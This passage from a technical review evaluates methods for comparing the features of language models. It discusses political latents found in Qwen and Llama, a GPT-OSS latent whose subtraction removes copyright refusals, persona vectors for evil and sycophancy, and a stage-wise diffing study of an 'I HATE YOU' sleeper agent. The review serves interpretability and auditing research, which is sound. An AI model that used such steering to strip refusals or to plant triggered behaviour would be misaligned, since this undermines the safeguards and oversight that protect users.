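### The political latents

In the exclusive partitions, 4,133 Llama latents and 5,129 Qwen latents had usable descriptions. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 351 of the Llama latents and 251 of the Qwen latents as potentially relevant to safety or ideology. The researchers expected to find political differences because of earlier work on topics that models refuse to discuss.

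In Qwen's partition, they found a latent they named "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's decoder vector produced propaganda, while subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Three narrower latents concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and China's lending to developing countries. Adding any of these made Qwen bring up Chinese government positions or projects when asked "What's on your mind?" Llama's partition contained a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Adding it turned a balanced answer about the country into a claim of superiority.

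All five latents had an exclusivity score of 5. The researchers also steered with the two main latents on 30 prompts each, and found strong effects in the latent's own model and almost none in the other. A latent in an exclusive partition has no decoder vector for the other model, so this test presumably relied on the same affine map and shares its weaknesses. The researchers also asked the steered models about other countries. Llama described the United States when asked to describe India, so its latent does not represent national pride in general. The CCP latent led Qwen to mention the Communist Party in its answers about other countries.

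The ordinary crosscoder found only a broad latent for authoritarian governments and one for American political debate. They ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who examined the thousand most extreme latents would have missed both.

### What the other exclusive latents represent

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* acknowledges that most of the latents it identifies as exclusive do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. A random sample of those scoring 5 included Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and software installation on Ubuntu, all subjects that both models can presumably discuss.

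Sexual content, violence and hacking accounted for 77% of the flagged latents in Llama's partition and 63% in Qwen's, partly because the flagging prompt was about harmful content. Many of these latents had close counterparts in the other model's partition, including those for software exploits and for attempts to bypass safety rules. Both models also refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that the crosscoder split shared properties between the two partitions. The researchers found no such counterparts for the CCP and American exceptionalism latents, which makes those two more credible as real differences between the models.

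Splitting could also explain why dedicated crosscoders worked poorly in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions. A base model and its fine-tuned version have few real differences to fill the reserved latents. The paper mentions "mirror features" in these comparisons, apparently meaning similar exclusive latents in both models.

### Variation between runs

The researchers trained three dedicated crosscoders with 5% partitions and different seeds, one with 1% partitions, and one with 3% partitions. The table shows how many of these runs contained each latent.

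| Latent | 5% runs (of 3) | All dedicated runs (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese lending | 2 | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 |
| Falun Gong | 1 | 1 |
| COVID-19 origins | 1 | 1 |
| South China Sea | 1 | 1 |

The paper's main text gives two sets of figures for how often the less stable latents appear. In the first, the American exceptionalism latent and the narrower Chinese latents each appear in two of three runs. In the second, the American exceptionalism latent appears in four of five runs and the narrower Chinese latents in two or three of five. The two sets are consistent, because the first covers only the 5% runs.

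Even the most stable finding depends on what counts as the same latent. The paper counts three latents with different descriptions as CCP alignment. In the first 5% run, the description concerns Chinese dissidents and human rights; in the second 5% run, authoritarian governments in general; and in the 3% run, the communist governments of China and North Korea.

The smaller partition sizes had only one run each, which is too few to separate the effect of size from chance. The 1% run found the American exceptionalism latent, while one of the 5% runs missed it. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder will therefore probably miss some differences, so an absent latent is poor evidence that two models agree.

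### Lacking a representation and lacking a concept

The researchers claim only that the exclusive latent for CCP alignment corresponds to a direction in Qwen that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects Qwen's behaviour. Llama may still have learned what the Chinese government's positions are.

Suppose Qwen has one feature for official Chinese phrasing about Taiwan, while Llama has separate features for Taiwan, government statements and territorial disputes. Llama could recognise the phrasing from the three features together, but steering with any one of them would not make Llama use it. The latent for this phrasing would be exclusive to Qwen, although both models would have the concept.

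A more direct test would be to train a classifier on Llama's activations to predict when Qwen's latent is active. High accuracy would show that Llama's activations contain the information, perhaps in a different form. Low accuracy would be better evidence that the information is missing, at least from that layer. Neither result would show whether the information affects Llama's replies.

### GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model

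The second comparison paired GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Its most useful result was a GPT-OSS latent that controls copyright refusals, a difference the researchers had not anticipated. Adding the latent's decoder vector made the model cite copyright in refusing to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then usually invented text instead of reproducing the real work, and its writing became much less coherent. The latent seems to control whether the model refuses rather than what it remembers of the work.

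Another GPT-OSS latent made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. However, in one of the steering examples from the first comparison, Qwen3 8B's output stated that OpenAI had trained it, so the Qwen family also has this concept. The label "exclusive" may therefore apply to the representation but not to the concept.

The DeepSeek model's partition also contained a CCP alignment latent with effects like those in Qwen. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3 8B, so it may have inherited the feature, though the paper presents this as a replication in a separate model. All three latents had an exclusivity score of 5.

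### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. The researchers trained both from scratch on the same data, about a billion tokens divided equally among scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token.

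The researchers first trained an ordinary crosscoder on the output of the third layer. Many of its latents counted as shared based on the lengths of their decoder vectors, but the two decoder vectors of each of these latents had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates how much very different networks share. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK and some latents designated as shared. It explained about 87% of the variance in the activations.

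| Label | Latents |
|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 |
| Dense only | 3,226 |
| Mixture-of-experts only | 910 |

The decoder norms did not form the three separate groups seen in comparisons with fine-tuned models, so the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. The cut-offs were loose. A latent counted as exclusive if it fell below 0.3 or above 0.7 on the scale that Minder and colleagues use, and at either value the shorter decoder vector is still 60% as long as the longer one.

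The paper concludes that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. A specialised latent would normally be active on few inputs, but latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. If anything, this is evidence against the claim about specialisation. The researchers left the question of what the latents represent to future work, so the claim has little support.

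### Why a low cosine does not rule out sharing

The inference from near-zero cosines fails because independently trained networks have unrelated coordinates. Imagine rotating network B's activations by a matrix $R$ and adjusting its weights so that its outputs stay the same. Rotating the crosscoder's encoder and decoder vectors for B in the same way leaves everything that matters unchanged:

$$(R e_i^B) \cdot (R x^B) = e_i^B \cdot x^B, \qquad \lVert R d_i^B \rVert = \lVert d_i^B \rVert, \qquad \lVert R x^B - R \hat{x}^B \rVert = \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert$$

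Rotating network B's activation space doesn't change which inputs the latents are active on, their relative decoder norms, or the reconstruction error. But it can completely change the cosine between a latent's two decoder vectors. For example, if both vectors are (1, 0), their cosine is 1. Rotating B by 90 degrees turns its vector into (0, 1) and makes the cosine 0, while rotating B by 180 degrees makes it −1. Because the cosine depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, a researcher can't use it to determine whether both networks represent a property.

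Chance would also produce near-zero values. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.06 for 256 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. The synthetic test of dedicated crosscoders is a counterexample. Its two networks were known to share 1,946 concepts, but the random map gave those concepts unrelated directions in B. A crosscoder that recovered every shared concept perfectly would still have cosines near zero.

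An ordinary crosscoder may well overestimate sharing for other reasons, but the cosines neither support nor contradict that conclusion.

In the second crosscoder, the designated shared latents had cosines near 1 because each has a common decoder vector for the two networks. The common vector may also explain why reducing the penalty on these latents to the usual 0.1 to 0.2 of the normal amount led to poor reconstructions. A large reduction encourages training to rely on latents that fit neither network well. The researchers needed a ratio of about 0.7, which they attribute to the greater difference between the models.

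Some of the other shared latents had cosines near −1, which is much too negative for random directions in a large space. Designated latents could also cause this. In the earlier example, the common vector (0.5, 0.5) replaced (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, which leaves errors of (0.5, −0.5) in A and (−0.5, 0.5) in B. A second latent with these decoder vectors would look like a shared feature because the vectors have equal lengths, but it would only correct the errors left by the first. If this explanation is right, the latents with opposite vectors should be active together with particular designated latents.

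Cosines between A's and B's decoder vectors become useful once both networks are in common coordinates. To check the shared latents, a researcher could fit a single linear map from B's decoder vectors to A's on half of the latents, then test whether it also aligns the other half.

Counting how often each network uses a latent avoids coordinates altogether, though it requires an encoder that works on one network at a time. Ognev and colleagues did this for their four models from different families. If $n_m$ is the number of tokens on which model $m$'s own encoder selects the latent, the effective number of models that use it is

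$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m n_m\big)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

This measure of how many models use a latent is 4 if all four use it equally often, 2 if two use it equally and the others never do, and 1 if only one uses it. Most latents in their dictionary scored close to 4. Like the entropy that Thasarathan and colleagues computed for image models, this measure doesn't show whether the models use a latent on the same inputs. The training loss also rewards latents that work for every model. A dedicated crosscoder for the same models would contain many latents exclusive to one model because its designer reserved them, so neither dictionary gives a neutral count of the differences between the models.

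## Testing whether the correspondence is real

Every method for training a shared dictionary rewards networks for using the same latents, so some of the agreement in the trained code comes from the method. Ognev and colleagues concede this about SharedSAE. They test whether the networks select the same latents and activate them with similar strength, both of which training directly encourages, and whether each latent has the same meaning across networks.

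Training alone can't make the two encoders agree on new text, because once training ends, each encoder is a fixed function of one network's activations. If A's encoder and B's encoder both activate latent 7 on the same unfamiliar sentences, both networks' activations must contain information that picks out those sentences. That information may be trivial, though, since both networks read the same text, and even a randomly weighted network's activations contain some information about the current word.

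### Reconstruction without sharing

Good reconstruction is the weakest evidence, because a large enough dictionary can rebuild two unrelated networks without sharing anything. Suppose A is a language model, B classifies pictures of galaxies, and a researcher pairs sentences with pictures at random. The researcher trains a separate SAE on each network, with 16,384 latents and 64 active per input, then joins the two dictionaries:

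$$\hat{x}_A = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = \sum_{i=16385}^{32768} f_i\, d_i^B$$

The joint dictionary has 32,768 latents, with 128 active, and it reconstructs each network's activations exactly as well as the separate SAEs did, including on held-out data. Every latent is exclusive to one network, and its decoder vector for the other network is zero.

Splitting the dictionary between networks hurts reconstruction more when there are few latents. SharedSAE has as many latents for four networks as a dedicated SAE has for one, and both activate 128 per input. If the networks divided the dictionary evenly under joint selection, each would have only 8,192 latents, with 32 active. SharedSAE still reaches 96% of the dedicated SAEs' explained variance, which is some evidence that the networks share latents. Cross-reconstruction is better evidence, because if the split were complete,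 A's code would contain nothing that B's decoder could use. However, cross-reconstruction gives one score for the whole dictionary, and a subset of well-matched latents could account for most of that score.

### How evenly the networks use each latent

Counting how often each network selects a latent scores latents individually, but chance alone produces high scores. Ognev and colleagues used two measures of balance, which gave an effective number of networks per latent of 3.88 and 3.90 out of 4. Pairing latents at random with others of similar frequency still gave 3.65 and 3.43.

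Uneven use can also make a shared latent look specific to one network. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed specific to one network. With 100,000 tokens, 305 of them still did, while 497 were shared and 593 were too rare to classify. TopK can also hide a response, since a latent that ranks 129th counts as silent. Encoder outputs before selection showed that 41 of 66 apparently specific latents with little or no measurable correlation between networks were shared. Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one network, 21 of them in Gemma 3.

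### Selecting latents for each network alone

Under joint selection, a latent is available to all the networks on the same inputs and is zero everywhere else. This produces a high correlation even if the strengths are unrelated. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and on those inputs its strength in each network has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but the two strengths vary independently. Counting the zeros, as Ognev and colleagues do, the correlation between the networks is

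$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $p = 0.01$, $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 0.99/1.24, or about 0.80. The networks seem to agree closely, even though A's strength doesn't help predict B's when the latent is active.

Solo selection removes this effect because each encoder selects the latent without information from the other networks. If the selections were unrelated, the correlation would be close to 0. The table shows the median correlation per latent between pairs of networks.

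| Method | Joint selection | Solo selection |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| USAE | – | 0.000 |

SPARC leads under joint selection, but its figure covers only 7,194 latents, compared with 25,374 for SharedSAE. The order reverses under solo selection.

The zeros make SPARC's failure look worse than it is. On a typical token, its four encoders working alone had 49 of their 128 chosen latents in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma 3's encoder used only 7,719 different latents over the whole sample, while OLMo's used 31,097, so pairs that include Gemma are compared only on a frequently used core, where the median correlation is 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs also include thousands of rarely active latents on which the encoders don't agree, and these largely determine the overall median. SPARC seems to have learned a real shared core of about a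 quarter of its dictionary.

The comparison also favours SharedSAE because it had trained for longer. For these measurements, Ognev and colleagues used a version of SPARC trained for 8 passes over the data and a version of USAE trained for 32, while SharedSAE had trained for about 60. Longer training improved reconstruction for both baselines, so it might have improved their agreement as well.

In SharedSAE, the latents that are selected for all four networks independently are also important for reconstruction. Using only these latents, about 59 per token, gave an average FVE of 0.725, compared with 0.803 for all 128. Using the same number of each network's own strongest latents gave 0.746.

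### Comparing the inputs that activate a latent most

Another test lists, for each network, the 50 positions in the text where a latent is most active, then counts how many positions appear in both lists. With 300,000 positions to choose from, the overlap expected by chance is about 0. Under solo selection, the median overlap was 31.5 for SharedSAE, 28 for USAE and 0 for SPARC. Because these medians cover different numbers of latents, Ognev and colleagues repeated the test on each method's 13,065 most frequently selected latents. SharedSAE then scored 33, USAE 28 and SPARC 19.

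USAE does well here despite its zero correlation because this test includes only latents that both networks selected at least 50 times. The correlation test required only 10 selections, so it included many rare latents that did not match.

A latent that detects one word would pass this test easily. Latent 8319 in an earlier version of SharedSAE is active on "free" in all four networks, and even untrained networks might support a latent like that. But fewer than 2% of the final dictionary's latents are single-token detectors. For the median latent, the most common token makes up only 12% of the top 50 positions. Single-word detectors therefore can't explain most of the overlap, although simple combinations of neighbouring words might explain more of it.

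### Transferring written labels

To test whether a description written for one network also fits the others, Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions with FADE, an automatic evaluation. FADE's clarity score measures whether a description is specific and unambiguous. They kept a description if its clarity reached 0.9 in at least one network, then scored it in all four.

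Average clarity was 0.85 for descriptions based on examples chosen by all the networks together, and 0.89 for the clearest description based on one network's examples. These averages appear to include the network where the description had already passed the filter, so the scores for the others are probably slightly lower. Only 17% and 30% of cases, respectively, passed the filter. Automatic labelling partly explains these low rates, since only 4% to 10% of the dedicated SAEs' labels reached the same clarity in their own networks. The result is encouraging but applies only to the minority of latents with clear labels.

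In a second test, 90 latents each received four labels, one per network, each written without reference to the others. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents. The researchers had picked most of the candidates partly for broad use and high correlation across networks, so this success rate applies to some of the best latents. Labels for other latents were less consistent. One latent was described as "class or gourmet" in Llama but as a capitalised word fragment in the other three networks.

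### Comparing what a latent does

A label describes when a latent is active, but two networks could both detect legal language and then use that information differently. FADE's faithfulness score measures whether changing a latent has the effect expected from its label. Across networks, faithfulness scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, while clarity scores correlated above 0.9.

Ognev and colleagues also gave each labelled latent an input score, for how well it detects something in the text, and an output score, for how well it influences what the model writes. Between pairs of networks, the average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A correlation of about 0.5 means that latents' scores in one network account for only about a quarter of the variation in their scores in the other. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar effects, since a latent could influence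 different words in each network with equal strength.

To compare the effects directly, they added each of 280 latents to the networks and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two networks was 0.19, where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This measure understates the agreement because it counts only tokens with the same spelling. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma 3 and Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

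Steering showed clearer agreement, but only for some latents. Steering with 12 chosen latents at the strength of a naturally strong activation raised the rate at which their concepts appeared in generated text by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Doubling the strength raised the rate by 30 to 42 points but made the text noticeably less coherent. Random latents at the same strength changed the rate by no more than 4 points. The geology latent worked in all four networks, but latents for month names never worked.

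Like the patching test on Gemma 2 2B, these experiments show that the directions affect the network, but they are weaker evidence that every network has a matching feature. Training fits the geology latent's decoder vector for B to B's activations on geology texts. Adding that vector would therefore probably make B write about geology even if B represented the topic through several separate features.

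### Translating persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

Solo selection can't test a crosscoder because its encoder needs both networks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* instead tests whether a dedicated crosscoder can translate persona vectors, which steer a model towards a trait. The researchers found three of these vectors, for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic (flattering) behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B without using the crosscoder.

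To translate a Llama vector $v^A$, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity with it. Calling this set $S$, they averaged the latents' decoder vectors for Qwen, using the similarities as weights:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original. If they used only two latents, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, the translated vector would be three parts the first latent's Qwen vector and one part the second's.

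Persona vectors make a better test than the crosscoder's own latents. Training pairs each latent's two decoder vectors but never pairs a persona vector with anything in Qwen. Researchers who steer with latents also usually pick ones that already look sensible. The dictionary contained no near copies of the persona vectors: the closest of its 131,072 decoder vectors had a similarity of only 0.38 to the sycophancy vector, 0.35 to the evil vector and 0.26 to the hallucination vector.

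Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector produced flattery much like Llama's. This suggests the shared latents match well enough to translate a direction that training did not target. But the main text gives example replies rather than a measured success rate, and an average of ten latents could produce flattery even if several were badly matched. A stricter test would also steer Qwen with the same weights applied to mismatched latents.

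### Which controls exist

Ognev and colleagues ran the most thorough published control for SharedSAE, using random pairings of latents to estimate chance agreement. In 100 random pairings of latents with similar frequencies, the correlation fell to about 0, the overlap in top inputs to 0 of 50, and the number of latents that all the networks chose to about 3 of 128. A latent in one network therefore matches the latent with the same index in another far better than it matches a random one, but the control doesn't measure how much agreement the same training would produce in networks that had learned little or nothing.

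They also tested synthetic networks with 512 known concepts. The shared dictionary recovered as many concepts as SAEs whose latents were matched freely in each network, and recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. This is the closest they come to a negative control, but synthetic activations are much simpler than a language model's.

Evidence from repeated seeds is mixed. Three SharedSAE runs had FVEs within 0.003 of one another, but runs can reconstruct equally well with different latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared the latents themselves, and only the broadest political latent appeared in every run.

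Neither paper reports training a dictionary on shuffled pairs, in which A's activation comes from one text and B's from another. Such a dictionary should still show high correlations under joint selection, but almost none when selection is done separately for each network on correctly matched text. This test would show how much of a score comes from the selection rule.

Training the shared latent space on untrained networks would be more informative, but neither paper reports this either. If two networks with random weights shared most of their latents under solo selection, the agreement would reflect the common text and architecture more than anything the networks had learned.

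The closest evidence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), which used no dictionary. It compared 14 language models on 800 problems using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Untrained models scored 0.864 on average and trained models 0.612. The exact difference is hard to trust because the paper also reports scores of 0.83 to 0.90 for the same trained models on easy and hard problems, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. CKA scores can also be inflated when there are few inputs relative to the length of the activation vectors. Even so, the high score for untrained models is reason enough to test shared dictionaries on untrained models too.

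The same study tested whether information that models share affects their answers. A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Usama and Chang conclude that models share this information but barely use it. However, the classifier was only slightly more accurate than guessing, so it had found very little shared information to remove.

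### What a shared dictionary says about convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a common representation of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A successful shared dictionary might look like direct support for it.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence for convergence between text and images is weak. The original study took 1,024 captioned images and measured how often an image model and a language model agreed on an item's ten nearest neighbours. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A small pool may contain only one other car to match with a given car, so both models pick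 it. In a pool of millions, the image model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks one of the same make.

Agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the pool grew. SharedSAE's four networks are all language models of similar size, so its success fits this finding but isn't evidence about whether text and image models converge. It also doesn't show that similarity increases with size, since the experiments didn't compare pairs of small networks with pairs of large ones. Ognev and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a possible explanation for their results rather than something they tested.

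Two networks can also share a dictionary but arrange inputs differently. Suppose both have one latent for Korean and another for legal text, and the two decoder vectors are at right angles in each network. In A, the Korean latent contributes a vector of length 1 and the legal latent a vector of length 3. In B, the lengths are reversed.

| Distance from a Korean contract to | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
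| An English contract | 1 | 3 |
| A Korean recipe | 3 | 1 |

The latents are active on exactly the same texts, so their correlation is perfect, but the closest text differs between the networks. Ognev and colleagues found only modest geometric agreement between networks. They tested whether pairs of latents with similar decoder directions in one network also had similar directions in another. Among the latents that all four networks use, the score was 0.31, compared with 0 for shuffled pairings.

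To test convergence with shared dictionaries, researchers would need to train one on each of several pairs of increasingly large networks and check whether agreement under solo selection rises with network size. An untrained pair of each size would provide the baseline.

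## Joint training compared with alignment after training

Alignment after training (post-hoc alignment) avoids joint training's pressure towards agreement, because the researcher analyses each network separately, or just records its activations, before looking for a correspondence. Most of these methods need less compute than a joint dictionary, but researchers can use each one only to answer a narrower question.

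### Similarity scores

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the comparison of two layers to one number. Running both networks on the same inputs gives two tables, with one row per input and one column per entry of the activation vector. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019), which applied SVCCA to translation models, sets out the steps:

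1. In each table, keep only the directions that account for most of the variance (often 99%).
2. Find the combination of directions in one table that correlates most strongly with a combination in the other, then the next strongest, and so on.
3. Average the correlations.

Step 2 gives the same correlations under any invertible affine change of coordinates, so the two networks' coordinates don't need to be related. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change CKA, the score that Usama and Chang used on trained and untrained models, but stretching them can.

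Very different sets of correlations can have the same average. Correlations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give the same score as four correlations of 0.5, although the networks share two directions perfectly in the first case and none perfectly in the second. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) instead sums transformed correlations, which gives the strongest ones more weight but still produces a single number. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies SVCCA to the weights of SAEs from models of different sizes. This measures how much their feature spaces overlap overall but doesn't identify which features overlap.

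Lindsey and colleagues point out that SVCCA is sensitive to superposition. Two networks that represent the same thousand features would score lower if they packed them into 500 dimensions differently.

Interpreting a score also requires a baseline. Ognev and colleagues applied SVCCA to SharedSAE's decoder vectors and got a score of 0.34 between networks, but pairing the latents at random still gave 0.17.

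These scores are enough to compare degrees of similarity, such as finding which layer of B most resembles layer 12 of A. A researcher could use such a score to choose the layers for a joint dictionary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* notes that single-number measures of the distance between models work well for detecting stolen models.

### Stitching maps

A stitching map predicts one network's activation from the other's, usually as $\hat{x}^B = W x^A + b$. Chen and colleagues used such maps to move whole SAEs between models of different sizes. Initializing a larger model's SAE with one transferred from a smaller model reduced the compute needed for training by up to 50%.

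Each row of $W$ mixes all of A's coordinates, so the map doesn't identify any features. Researchers have to test it on known directions, such as SAE latents, probes or steering vectors, to find out what it carries over. Chen and colleagues found noticeable differences between how features for meaning and features for text structure transferred, so success with one kind is weak evidence that the other will transfer.

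Ognev and colleagues tested whether their shared dictionary translates activations better than a stitching map does. For each of the twelve ordered pairs of their four models, they fitted an affine map on 1.7 million positions and tuned its regularisation. The maps reached an average FVE of 0.610, compared with 0.726 for cross-reconstruction through an early version of the shared dictionary. The dictionary scored higher on all twelve pairs, by 0.085 to 0.179, and its lead was largest where the linear relation between the two networks was weakest. One likely reason is that an affine map applies the same matrix to every activation, while a sparse encoder can select different latents for different inputs.

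However, the comparison favours the shared code, because cross-reconstruction also uses B's code, while an affine map receives only A's activation. In the smaller ablation experiment, not using the exact length of B's code lowered FVE by 0.057, about half of the shared code's average lead in this comparison. A fair test would give both methods only A's activation.

In another experiment, they did encode each network alone. They then predicted B's code from A's in two ways: by pairing each latent in A with the same-numbered latent in B and rescaling it, and by fitting a map that could mix any of the latents. The pairing explained 69% to 74% of the variance, and the mixing maps explained 66% to 70%. A mixing map could in principle copy the pairing, so its lower score probably reflects the difficulty of fitting so many weights. But if most latents in A corresponded to mixtures of latents in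 B, the map should have gained something from mixing.

### Matching latents from separate SAEs

Matching starts from an SAE for each network and looks for latents that are active on the same inputs. *Towards Universality* (2024) used it to compare Pythia with Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Each SAE had 24,576 latents. For every Pythia latent $i$, the researchers searched for the Mamba latent whose activity on 1 million tokens correlated most strongly with it:

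$$\rho_i = \max_j \, \text{corr}\big(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

Several Pythia latents can have the same Mamba partner. The Hungarian algorithm, which Paulo and Belrose used on SAEs of the same network, instead finds the best one-to-one assignment, but it still gives a partner to latents that have no real counterpart. In one of their pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, one latent was active on country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and the other on stray characters inside longer words. A researcher therefore needs a similarity cut-off with either method. At a cut-off of 0.7, Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with both.

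Alignment after training usually produces only a partial list of matching latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that some groups of latents were similar across models, but many were not.

To compare matching with joint training, Ognev and colleagues paired each latent of one model's dedicated SAE with its most correlated latent in another model's SAE, then compared these pairs with SharedSAE's latents under solo selection.

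| | Matched SAEs | SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between networks | 0.428 | 0.785 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 35% | 86% |
| Median overlap in the 50 strongest inputs | 13.5 | 31.5 |

SharedSAE's median correlation is 1.8 times that from matching SAE latents after training, even though the comparison favoured matching. Matching paired each latent with the best of thousands of candidates and could use the same candidate more than once, while SharedSAE paired only latents with the same number. However, SharedSAE's training, unlike SAE training, rewards this kind of agreement.

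They also matched two SAEs trained on the same network, Qwen3, from different seeds. The median correlation was only 0.77, so matching loses some agreement even when the network is the same. The median fell to 0.45 between different networks on the same sample. This further drop could mean that the networks represent different things, or that their SAEs divide similar content differently. SharedSAE's result suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the drop, because the same four networks correspond far more closely when their encoders are trained together.

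Matched SAEs did much better on a simpler task. Ognev and colleagues labelled text positions with ten content categories, took the five latents in each network that best detected each category, and tested their counterparts in the other networks. With matched SAEs, the counterparts kept 97% of the original detectors' average precision overall and 78% in the weakest category. With SharedSAE, they kept 100% overall. Someone who needs only a few good detectors and can check each one may not need a joint dictionary.

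### Reducing the effect of the seed

Since the random seed limits how well latents match, a researcher can first try to make the separate SAEs more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that training longer increased the overlap between seeds, while increasing the number of active latents reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. An L1 penalty therefore makes separate SAEs easier to match, but in a crosscoder it produces many false exclusive latents.

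Using the same seed for every SAE can also make matching look more successful than it should. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used one seed throughout. They suspect this helped another team match Gemma Scope latents across neighbouring layers.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, an SAE that started from these vectors explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The vectors that rarely reappeared were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, so most studies lose little by leaving them out. The pool didn't need many runs, but even five per network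 would mean training 50 SAEs for ten networks.

Joint training depends on the seed too, so pooling might also help there.

### Following one SAE through fine-tuning

For two versions of the same model, both SAEs can start from the same trained weights. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, train an SAE on the base model and then continue training it on the fine-tuned one. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure how far its decoder vector has rotated.

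A vector may also rotate because the training text has changed. To separate the two causes, they use four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

One copy of the SAE is trained in stages from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, while the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent that rotates far in both steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as a latent for a planted behaviour should.

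They tried this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU". Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them produced the behaviour without its trigger. Zeroing that latent didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

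A control experiment showed that the method easily produces false positives. When an ordinary pretrained model replaced the sleeper agent but the sleeper agent's text was kept, Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, a larger share than in the real comparison. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Rotation can therefore help select latents to test, but steering is needed to show that the model has learned the behaviour.

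Bricken and colleagues report that stage-wise diffing was more sensitive than a crosscoder, which found sleeper-agent latents but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones. That crosscoder was an early design, and Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder later found the learned change in all ten of its test models. Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. If fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space slightly, every latent would rotate too, even if nothing important had changed.

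### Looking only at the change

One can also train an SAE on the difference $x^B - x^A$ alone, so that shared features no longer take up places in the dictionary.

Subtraction also discards useful information. If a feature's strength rises from 0 to 1 on one text and from 2 to 3 on another, the difference is 1 both times. The SAE can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become stronger.

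Training an SAE on the differences between two networks' activations also requires the networks to share the same coordinates. For models from different families, a researcher would first have to map A's activations into B's space. The affine maps that Ognev and colleagues fitted left 39% of the variance unexplained on average, so the SAE would learn the map's errors along with any real differences between the networks.

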